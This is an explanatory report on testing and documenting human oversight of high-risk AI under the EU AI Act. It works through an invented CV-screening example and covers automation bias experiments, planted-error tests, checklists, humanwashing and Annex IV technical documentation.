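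Researchers don't all define hits and false alarms the same way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. By that definition, the same recruiters have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their d′ is still 1.53, but c changes sign. A provider that copies a threshold from a published study has to check which definition the study used.

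Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, which first requires someone to choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) retells one of their examples. A provider treats a system as unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer may still judge the selection fair. Whether the overseer has missed an error depends on the standard chosen.

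### Running a test with planted errors

The provider first has two people carefully read old applications to find wrong recommendations that the screener actually made. Reversing correct recommendations at random would be quicker, but many of the resulting errors would be too easy to spot, such as a "reject" for an outstanding candidate. Applications on which the two readers disagree should be left out of the main score, because nobody can say whether an override was right.

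The test also needs correct recommendations, including some that look odd. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards them for being suspicious. For example, the system might correctly recommend inviting a payroll clerk who spent ten years as a chef and then qualified at night school. The recruiter's response shows whether they read the evidence or override anything unusual.

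Recruiters then review 25 applications in 75 minutes, which is their normal pace. They should know that some recommendations may be wrong, as in real work, but not how many. Afterwards the team shows them the planted errors, so the session also serves as training.

To find out what the AI contributes, the provider also needs judgements made without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable design. Nine radiologists each read 20 scans of brain arteries twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart so that they would forget the cases. Half of the scans came with at least one false AI finding.

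The number of errors needed depends on how precisely the provider wants to know the hit rate:

n = 1.96² × H × (1 − H) ÷ margin²

Estimating a hit rate of 60% to within ten percentage points requires 93 errors. At the natural error rate of 5%, recruiters would have to process 1,860 applications to encounter that many, which takes 93 hours at three minutes each.

Raising the share of errors in the test saves most of this time, but the provider still needs enough correct recommendations to measure the false-alarm rate. If recruiters actually override 2% of correct recommendations, the provider needs about 520 correct recommendations to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.2%. Adding the 93 errors brings the total to about 613 applications, 15% of them with a wrong recommendation. Fifteen recruiters could process them in about two hours each.

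These figures treat every decision as independent, but some recruiters are consistently more accurate than others. With about six errors per recruiter and a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the provider needs roughly 1.5 times as many errors for the same precision, or about 23 recruiters instead of 15.

Six errors are also too few to assess an individual recruiter. Many recruiters will catch all or none of them, and the z-score for a hit rate of 0% or 100% is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so a recruiter who catches all six gets a hit rate of 6.5 ÷ 7, or 93%.

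A more serious drawback of adding errors is that people look harder when they keep finding some. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera similarly found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who catch 60% of the errors in a test with a 15% error rate will therefore probably catch a smaller share when they oversee a screener with a 5% error rate.

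When errors are rare, people seem to become mainly less willing to report them, while their sensitivity changes less. The d′ from an enriched test is therefore a better guide to daily work than the hit rate from that test. The provider can check the hit rate with a smaller test at the natural error rate. A test of 800 applications with 40 errors gives a margin of ±15 percentage points, which is enough to detect a drop from 60% to 30%.

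Starting with a run of correct outputs also makes a test more realistic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this in the mammogram study that the EDPS cites. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and the AI was simulated.

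Tests of human oversight can compare designs as well as certify one. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and how the screen presented the AI's output changed how well they detected errors.

### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

The experiment closest to CV screening comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes for the hiring scenario and decided how much of a loan to pay back for the lending scenario.

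The researchers trained AI models on the results. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The screen showed each applicant's overall grade and how every characteristic contributed to it. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

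The professionals followed the discriminatory, generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

They did all this without following the AI much. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following every recommendation. A low rate of agreement with the AI therefore doesn't prove that overseers are protecting anyone, because a small influence in the same direction across many decisions is enough to disadvantage a group.

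The researchers had also warned participants using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so awareness alone did not prevent discrimination. But the participants had a financial reason to follow the AI, because the generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one on the researchers' data (91.3% against 84.5%). In later interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

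Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. They also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. This claim goes further than their data, in which personal preferences influenced choices equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Because the professionals were choosing between applicants rather than checking for errors, the study yields no hit rate that a provider could use as a benchmark. The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents the lesson as a need to go beyond purely human checks.

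### Clinicians and a failing AI

In Wang and colleagues' crossover study of knee scans, 40 clinicians each assessed 200 ligaments with and without AI. Because every clinician worked under both conditions, differences in skill between them could not distort the comparison. To help reduce automation bias, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate when the AI would correct clinicians and when it would mislead them.

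Their best-known result, that automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors made with AI, is easy to misread because it does not show whether AI reduced the total number of errors. If clinicians made 1,000 errors without AI and 400 with it, automation bias would account for 182 of the 400, yet the AI would still have prevented far more errors than it caused. A provider should report the total number of errors as well as the share caused by automation bias.

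Another test of oversight is whether people notice when a good system breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings and fell to 60%, 50% and 0% on the following sets of ten. In the last set, the picture of the sound did not match the recording.

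Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its advice. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

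Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, a step similar to the provisional view in the redesigned screener. This did not help, and in the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in their own first judgements fell, although those judgements had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

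This result conflicts with the earlier experiment on meal ingredients, in which designs that delayed the advice reduced over-reliance. The heart-sound study is small, more than a third of its participants were students, and few real systems fail so completely. But its participants had medical training and were doing a task from their own field. The provisional view takes each recruiter 12.5 minutes a day, so the provider should test the screener with and without it before asking employers to commit that time.

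Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight may count as successful if people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than people alone. In the CV example, 88.5% of decisions are correct with the current overrides, against 95% for the screener alone, so oversight fails the first standard. It would still pass the second if recruiters without AI got only 85% right. A provider could pick whichever comparison makes its oversight look better, so it should choose before the test and report both. The comparison with the AI alone is more relevant because Article 14 is about reducing the system's risks.

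### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) examined whether training might help. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

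On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. The researchers counted 44.4% of cases among cadets and 45.1% among the public as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

Each of these percentages includes trials with the other kind of advice in its denominator, so they are not the error rates a provider needs. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to the researchers' statistical model. The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to correct. The public's 1,592 trials are close to the number of easier trials with AI advice that 702 people would have had (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560). The 45% therefore probably includes many people who had nothing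 to change because their first answer was already right. A provider can avoid this problem by separately counting the cases in which the recruiter's provisional view differed from the recommendation.

The comparison is also weak evidence for training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Cadets were better at the task from the start, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. Their advantage remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but other differences between cadets and civilians could explain it. An employer could better test whether its training works by randomly assigning recruiters to receive it before or after the test.

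### Why people and AI often do worse together

The main meta-analysis of human-AI teams, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) highlights the meta-analysis's finding that adding people made performance worse when the AI was better than they were, but that the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI.

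This is a concern for the CV screener, which is wrong about 5% of applications, while two recruiters labelling the same CVs disagreed on 15%. If the provider improves the model without helping recruiters recognise its errors, their overrides may do even more damage. At an error rate of 1%, recruiters who caught 60% of the model's errors would introduce more errors than they fixed if they also overrode more than about 0.6% of its correct outputs.

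The experiments behind the average varied widely, and most did not study trained overseers with a defined role. A lower average also does not mean that an employer should remove the recruiters, who may know things about an applicant that the AI does not and are the only ones who can respond to a fault that no test anticipated. *Beyond AI advice* reports better accuracy from collecting human and AI judgements independently and then combining them. Recruiters using the screener could judge a sample of applications without seeing any recommendation, then send each disagreement to a second reader. This would keep the AI's advice from influencing their judgements but take more time.

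### Checklists or experiments

An authority could check oversight with a checklist or by demanding a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes these as the two ends of a range. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. It costs little to use, and two auditors will usually reach the same answer. However, the original screener, with its override hidden in a menu, could pass such a checklist once it had a stop button and a training video.

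A list of oversight measures can always include more items on skills, working hours or interface details, but no list can establish that the items together produce effective oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, similarly argues that assigning and training someone is a poor proxy for that person's ability to intervene.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect errors and override them correctly. This gives direct evidence, but running the experiment requires expertise that many providers lack, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a provider should repeat the experiment, for example after a model update or a change of staff. Because a single experiment, such as one on a particular type of explanation, settles little, Langer and colleagues expect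 that standards may have to rely on meta-analyses.

They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by requiring an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper does not test this. A checklist can also give a clear but wrong answer, which would not trigger an experiment. Dividing the work by subject would be safer. An auditor can establish by inspection whether the stop button works and whether the recruiter's account has permission to override, but only a test can show whether recruiters recognise wrong recommendations.

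The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes mandatory tests of whether people using each high-risk AI system can use its good advice and ignore or correct its bad advice. This is reasonable for a screening tool that processes 2,000 job applications a month at each of several customers. For a small firm with one customer, finding 23 recruiters for a two-hour test may cost more than the system earns. The firm could share a test with providers of similar products, or run a smaller test and draw weaker conclusions from it.

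Langer and colleagues warn that without agreed criteria, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept explanations that the provider wrote afterwards. The provider can at least commit to its own criteria in advance. For the screener, it could require that fewer wrong decisions remain after recruiters' review than the screener makes alone, with 95% confidence, and that recruiters catch at least half of the wrong rejections in every group the provider has chosen to examine.

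### Who is responsible for automation bias

If recruiters fail the test, the cause may be outside the provider's control. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They list causes of this bias that psychologists have proposed, including tiredness, personality, training, workload, accountability, the social environment and the interface. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but most of the other causes depend on the employer or the recruiter.

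Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should still cover the causes of this bias that deployers control, because the competence, training and support it requires have to fit the purpose of Article 14. This reading is plausible, but an employer could object that legislators would have stated the duty explicitly if they had wanted to impose it on deployers.

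They also argue that a provider can't comply just by displaying a notice, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The evidence on warnings is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made non-experts less likely to take on the AI's bias in experiments using a simulated medical task. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also received a warning, but the discriminatory AI still influenced them.

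A law that names only automation bias may encourage the opposite mistake, overcorrection. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider could protect itself by designing the system to make overseers overcorrect, for example by expressing doubt about its outputs. Suppose such messages raise the recruiters' hit rate from 60% to 70% but also raise their false-alarm rate from 3% to 6%. Automation bias would fall, but wrong decisions would rise from 97 to 144 a month.

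A breach would be difficult to prove because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision is not proof of automation bias. The recruiter might have made the same mistake without the AI. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight, such as the warnings people received and the time they spent on each decision. This evidence would fall far short of showing that a careful recruiter would have decided differently about a rejected applicant.

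As a remedy, they propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction, cover all relevant biases and ideally bind deployers too. They say testing every oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will demand it and offer a checklist verified by psychologists as the alternative. Referring to current research would keep the standards up to date, but a small provider would have to decide which of two conflicting studies, such as those on provisional views, represents the state of research.

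### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms on the grounds that a person is nominally in charge, and let agencies and vendors blame that person when something goes wrong.

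Wilson and colleagues call the marketing version of this "humanwashing", after greenwashing. A company promotes its system by advertising a "human in the loop" without saying what the person does or whether it makes any difference. They add that companies can benefit legally from the practice, since some protections in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The screener's provider would be humanwashing if it advertised that "a recruiter makes every decision" while knowing that recruiters have three minutes per application and add more errors than they remove.

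The experiments partly support Green's premise. The professionals did not stop a discriminatory AI, and most of the physicians did not notice a failing one. But the physicians corrected some of its errors, and the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice. Sterz and colleagues respond to such mixed evidence by working out what effective oversight requires, so organisations can design for it. Poor results from overseers without time, training or feedback don't show that better-equipped overseers would also fail.

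Oversight also has value that error rates do not measure. *Better together* links human oversight to fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy, as well as to the correction of bias. An applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for a rejection, even if that person is no more accurate than the screener. But a recruiter who has not read the CV can offer neither accountability nor much empathy.

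Unlike many of the policies Green criticises, the AI Act requires oversight in addition to other duties. Under Article 14(2), oversight addresses risks "in particular" where they persist despite the other requirements, so a provider cannot use oversight by recruiters to excuse biased data or an inaccurate model. But where providers assess their own compliance, no outside body has to check before release whether they tested their oversight, so much of Green's criticism still applies.

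Green proposes moving from human to institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

A planted-error test could supply the evidence for the first stage of Green's proposal. The Act has no equivalent of the second stage, public approval. A city council that buys the screener must send its fundamental rights impact assessment to an authority, but it does not need anyone's approval. Green's proposal concerns governments, and public approval would suit a private employer poorly. However, a works council could play a similar role by examining the test results before the employer introduces the screener.

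Evidence addresses Green's objection only if the provider must act on a bad result. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the provider would have to give recruiters better information, specify more time for each application or restrict the screener to jobs for which recruiters can recognise its errors, and then test again. If no version passes, the provider should not sell the screener as a system that recruiters can effectively oversee.

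## Producing the technical documentation

A market surveillance authority that has doubts about the screener will probably start with its technical documentation. By then, the designers who ran the tests may have left the company, so a stranger has to be able to follow what they did and why.

### What Annex IV requires and who reads the file

Article 11 requires the documentation to include at least the elements listed in Annex IV. Engineers supply many of these, such as the architecture, the hardware and the cybersecurity measures. Others depend wholly or partly on design work.

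| Annex IV entry | What design work supplies | Example for the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended purpose | Description of the context of use | Recruiters screening applications for office jobs |
| 1(g) and 1(h) User interface and instructions for use | Annotated screenshots, tested instructions | What recruiters see when the system can't read a CV |
| 2(b) Design choices, with reasons and assumptions about people | Observation notes, prototypes, rejected alternatives | Why the recommendation appears after the CV |
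| 2(e) Assessment of oversight measures | Tests with planted errors | Recruiters' hit rate and false-alarm rate |
| 2(g) Testing procedures and reports | Reports of formative and summative tests | How many recruiters misread a label |
| 3 Limitations, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Groups chosen with recruiters and applicants, observed use errors | The error rate for applicants with a career break |
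| 5 Risk management | The table of use errors | Block rejection on Fridays |
| 6 Changes during the system's life | Reasons for changing the interface | The new label for unreadable CVs |

The annex requires only a "basic" description of the interface, so a provider could comply without mentioning that the override is hidden in a menu. Punzi and colleagues suggest adding screenshots, walkthroughs of typical tasks, and a description of how the interface indicates what it hides by default, such as candidates the system has cut from a list. The entry on testing is much stricter. It covers "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible, so a test that recruiters failed belongs in the file too.

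The intended purpose needs particular care because the provider defines it in several places. The definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act covers the instructions for use, the sales materials and the provider's statements as well as the technical documentation. If the provider limits the screener to office jobs in the technical documentation but promises "better hiring for every vacancy" in a brochure, an authority could conclude that the intended purpose includes warehouse jobs and ask for the tests covering them.

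The provider's own staff check the file first, before a manager signs the declaration of conformity. Notified bodies read the files of the systems they assess, and authorities can ask for any provider's file. The employer normally receives only the instructions for use.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, so the file for a screener released in December 2027 must be kept until December 2037. By then, it may be impossible to run the original version, and screenshots and short screen recordings would be the only way to see what recruiters saw. Recordings of test participants are personal data, so the provider should keep the results and remove names and faces as soon as it can.

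Smaller companies can write their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. Small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, can now use it too. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from a trade association that lobbied for the change, stresses that notified bodies must accept the simplified documentation. This makes little difference to the screener's provider, which doesn't need a notified body. The form also doesn't reduce the testing that the provider has to document, only the writing.

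### A document with two groups of users

The technical documentation has two groups of users: engineers, who often don't know the law, and assessors, many of whom don't know the system. An HCI specialist would treat the documentation as a design problem and study both groups.

Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. The practitioners answered datasheet questions about their own data, but often had difficulty supplying what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. They also didn't connect the questions with the harms the questions were meant to prevent. They wanted documentation that fitted their existing tools and was automated as much as possible.

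Readers of technical documentation can also disagree about whether it is adequate. In *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025), three legal experts judged the documentation of two AI systems against 65 yes-or-no questions. They disagreed on 22% of the questions for one system and 32% for the other, mostly about how much detail was enough. For example, one document stated that "a dedicated team of data scientists" had developed the system, without naming anyone. Two of the experts thought this failed to identify the people responsible, but the third accepted it.

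The experts spent about 90 minutes on each document of roughly 20 pages, or less than a minute and a half per question. At that speed, a reader will not find a usability result on page 140 of an appendix.

The provider can test the file much as it tests the instructions for use. It could ask a lawyer and an engineer from another team to look up in it what happens when the screener can't read a CV, and what evidence there is that recruiters understand this. If they give up or reach different answers, the entry needs rewriting. Watching an engineer fill in a blank entry is just as useful, because it shows where the engineer has to guess what a question means.

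### Why documentation is thin

The law is hard to translate into concrete tasks. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review of research on regulatory compliance in software. Of the 255 studies in the review that reported a challenge, 96 (38%) listed abstract regulations as one. An engineer who has to list the "key design choices" can reasonably wonder whether a button's position counts. For the screener it does, because recruiters who see the recommendation first may look for reasons to agree with it.

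Technical documentation can also become outdated. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language models, describes an institution in which engineers run the tests, managers approve the release, and compliance or risk staff supervise the process. The release documents come after the test run, so if the engineers then repeat or update the tests, the filed document can describe a run that no longer matches the system.

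*Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. These cards were voluntary, so a legal duty may make documentation more complete, but an assessor of the screener needs the information on limitations and evaluation that developers often left out.

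Some tools prompt people to write documentation while they work. *Documentation Matters* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Themisto, which automatically drafts explanations of code in computational notebooks, where data scientists combine code with notes. The 24 practitioners who tested it spent less time writing, and the drafts reminded them to explain code they would otherwise have ignored. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) describes a notebook tool that nudges data scientists to complete a model card, especially the sections on ethics, and reports benefits in a lab study.

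In *Design of a Quality Management System*, Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma (2024) went further and connected their prototype directly to an AI system. The prototype runs technical checks on the system, and its design lets the results of the risk and data checks feed into the technical documentation. This deals well with outdated test runs, at least for tests that a computer can run, but such a connection cannot show why a recruiter misread a label.

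For design work, a simpler prompt may be enough. The provider could require designers to give a one-sentence reason for every change to the screener's interface and link to the observation or test behind it. Designers in a hurry will sometimes enter a vague reason such as "improved layout", so a colleague should read the reasons when approving the change.

### Comparing documentation formats

Several formats offer a ready-made structure for the documentation. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model cards. *Use Case Cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format for describing what a system is for and who interacts with it. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) provides a format for a one-page overview of a whole system and its risks. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) provides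 a template for a longer report on how people use a system and how it affects them.

| Format | Content | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Model details, intended use, performance by group, data, ethical considerations | Proposal by researchers | Two worked examples |
| Use case card | Intended purpose, users and their interactions with the system | Co-design with EU policy experts and scientists | Review by 11 experts familiar with the AI Act |
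| AI Card | Nine sections, including intended use, components, human involvement, risks and planned changes | Consultation with digital policy researchers at the European Commission | Survey of 23 students |
| Impact assessment report | A system's use, risks and wider effects | Co-design with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts | Completed for a real system, then compared with a generic template by 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts |

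None of these covers all of Annex IV. Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons, which found that model cards and similar formats cover data and models fairly well but give little information about the complete system and its context of use. Use case cards describe the purpose but leave out technical information and risk management.

The section on human involvement makes AI Cards especially useful to designers. It records whether each group of people takes part actively, knows about the AI, and can opt out of, challenge, correct or reverse its output. The screener's card might show that the recruiter can correct and reverse a recommendation, while the applicant can challenge it but not opt out. A reader would quickly notice this difference on the card, whereas in the full file the two facts might be 50 pages apart. Software can also search the card's machine-readable version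 for, say, every risk that has no countermeasure.

The evidence that AI Cards work is weak. Students taking master's courses in data protection or law gave the format 66.3 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which the average product scores about 68. About 30% of them also held notable positions in industry, public bodies or charities. They rated the format after a presentation, and the example was an invented system for supervising online exams. None of them had to complete a card or use one to make a decision. The students also suggested adding the system's limitations, which are a serious omission from a summary meant to support compliance.

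The impact assessment report has better evidence behind it. Its designers completed it for an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company, and the practitioners and compliance experts who read it found that it gave them the information they needed. Several practitioners also thought it could guide early design. However, all eight practitioners worked for that company, and a meeting assistant is much less sensitive than a hiring tool.

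The templates in *TechOps* come closest to a full file, with separate forms for data, models and applications. *TechOps* tests the application template on a safety system for construction sites. This test and the report on the meeting assistant are both real documentation tasks, but neither was part of a conformity assessment. Until the high-risk duties apply, nobody can know which format an authority will find convincing. A sensible provider would keep the order and numbering of Annex IV and use a card as a summary at the front.

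### From requirements to questions and evidence

A heading such as "assessment of the human oversight measures" gives an engineer little idea of what to write. HR-RAI, a question set published by Punzi and colleagues in November 2026, breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions about hiring systems. The researchers worked with software developers and compliance staff at Intesa Sanpaolo. They first agreed on terms and an example system, then turned each legal provision into questions, and finally looked for information that a provider could not get.

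The questions in HR-RAI are specific enough to reveal missing work. A provider that has only a training video, for example, will find it hard to answer those for the oversight entry in Annex IV. HR-RAI asks which tests, drills or usability studies show that overseers can detect anomalies and override or stop the system. It also asks what evidence shows that the measures against automation bias work, and how the provider will reassess oversight after a change to the model, the data or the interface.

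Other mappings are less demanding on this point. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) links the Act's requirements to ways of verifying them. It distinguishes controls, which are processes and safeguards such as a documented policy, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of its seven methods for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, including the one that assesses whether people can supervise the system. An assessor who followed this mapping could approve the screener's oversight without seeing any results from recruiters.

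HR-RAI has gaps as well. Its example system uses another company's model without further training, so the toolkit marks the Annex IV entry on training data as not applicable. The screener's provider trains its own model and would have to add questions about its training data. HR-RAI also follows the 2024 text of the Act, in which the rules on sensitive data were still in Article 10. No applicants or outside organisations took part in the design, and Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the toolkit with users. Answering 488 questions at 15 minutes each would take one person 122 hours, or about three working weeks. A small firm could start with the questions linked to the most serious risks in its own table.

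### What a provider can't learn about someone else's model

The screener's provider might replace its own model with a general-purpose model, which another company trained for many different tasks. The provider would still be responsible for the whole system, but it would no longer know how an important part of it was developed.

The Act entitles a company that builds a screener on another company's model to only some of the information about that model. Under Article 53, the model's maker must give it the information in Annex XII, which covers the model, its development and the origin of its data in general terms. Annex XI is more detailed and includes the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them. Only the AI Office and national authorities are entitled to that information, so an authority could know more about the model inside the screener than the company that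 has to defend it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't close this gap, according to Punzi and colleagues. The code is voluntary, and its standard documentation form largely keeps the division between the two annexes. Article 25(4) requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The AI Office may recommend model terms for these agreements but had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. A small software company negotiating with one of the largest AI companies is unlikely to get terms much better than the standard ones.

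Whether a model is open or closed affects what the provider can put in the technical documentation. The provider can examine which parts of a CV influenced a score only if the model is open. Otherwise, it has to change the CV and see whether the score changes. Scoring 200 CVs with and without a career break, and changing nothing else, would still give good evidence of any unequal treatment, though it wouldn't reveal the cause.

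Updates are harder to manage, because the supplier decides when the model changes. The provider can rerun a fixed set of 1,000 CVs after every update. If 30 recommendations change, a recruiter can read those 30 CVs carefully in four hours and judge whether the changes are improvements. This check won't reveal old errors that the new model repeats. If the new errors are of a different kind, for instance more plausible, recruiters may catch fewer of them, so the provider also has to repeat the test with planted errors.

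### One entry for the CV screener

The entry below follows one risk from the observation of recruiters to the final test. The whole example is invented, including the dates and version number.

| Part of the entry | Content | Place in Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output (Article 14(4)(a) and (c)) | 2(e) |
| Observation | Some applicants have only paper documents and upload scans | 2(b) |
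| Risk | A recruiter takes missing text for missing qualifications and rejects a suitable applicant. Serious, occasional | 5 |
| Design decision | No recommendation when text extraction fails. The label reads "The system could not read this CV" and links to the original document | 2(b), 2(e) |
| Rejected alternative | The label "not read", which two of five recruiters took to mean that no colleague had opened the application | 2(b) |
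| Threshold, set on 1 March 2027 | At least 95% of recruiters distinguish an unread CV from a recommended rejection, with 95% confidence | 2(g) |
| Result, 30 April 2027, version 3.2 | 59 recruiters tested, no failures | 2(g) |
| Remaining limit | No participant used a screen reader. Separate test planned for June 2027 | 3 |
| Review | The head of design repeats the test if the label, the layout or the text extraction changes | 6 |

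An assessor can read the entry from top to bottom to see how the provider met the requirement, or start with the test report to find out why the provider ran the test. The entry also helps the provider, because if an engineer replaces the text extraction software in version 3.3, the last row shows which test result may no longer hold.

Medical device makers and software engineers have long used such links, which they call traceability. With all the entries in one table, the provider can search for risks that have no test and design features that nobody can justify. The provider should fill in each row when the work happens, as with datasheets, because someone who reconstructs the entry a year later will probably remember the final label but not the misunderstanding that led to it.

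Without a record of the rejected alternative, a new designer might shorten the label to "not read" to save space.

### AI tools that check and draft the file

Because legal advice is expensive, Sovrano and colleagues examined whether AI could find gaps in draft documentation before a lawyer read it. They wrote drafts for a credit approval system and a system that predicts medical costs, based on IBM tutorials. Each draft lacked about half of the required information, and most of these gaps were deliberate.

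They then had three tools answer the 65 questions, which came from Annex IV and Articles 9, 13 and 14 of the proposed Act. Two were the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which read the documentation directly. The third, DoXpert, searched for the paragraphs closest to each question and had GPT-4 answer from those alone. DoXpert was right on 82% of the questions for one system and 83% for the other, compared with about 70% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-3.5.

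These figures combine two kinds of mistake that matter differently to a provider. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out the counts for both drafts together:

| Tool | Missing items found, out of 67 | Existing items wrongly called missing, out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 30 |
| DoXpert | 48 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 approved almost everything. DoXpert was the most accurate overall but missed 19 gaps, while GPT-4 missed only nine. GPT-4 may have been the better choice for this step, because an engineer might be able to check 30 false alarms in an afternoon, whereas an undetected gap could later be found by an authority. Two of the researchers, who were computer scientists, not lawyers, provided the correct answers used to measure accuracy.

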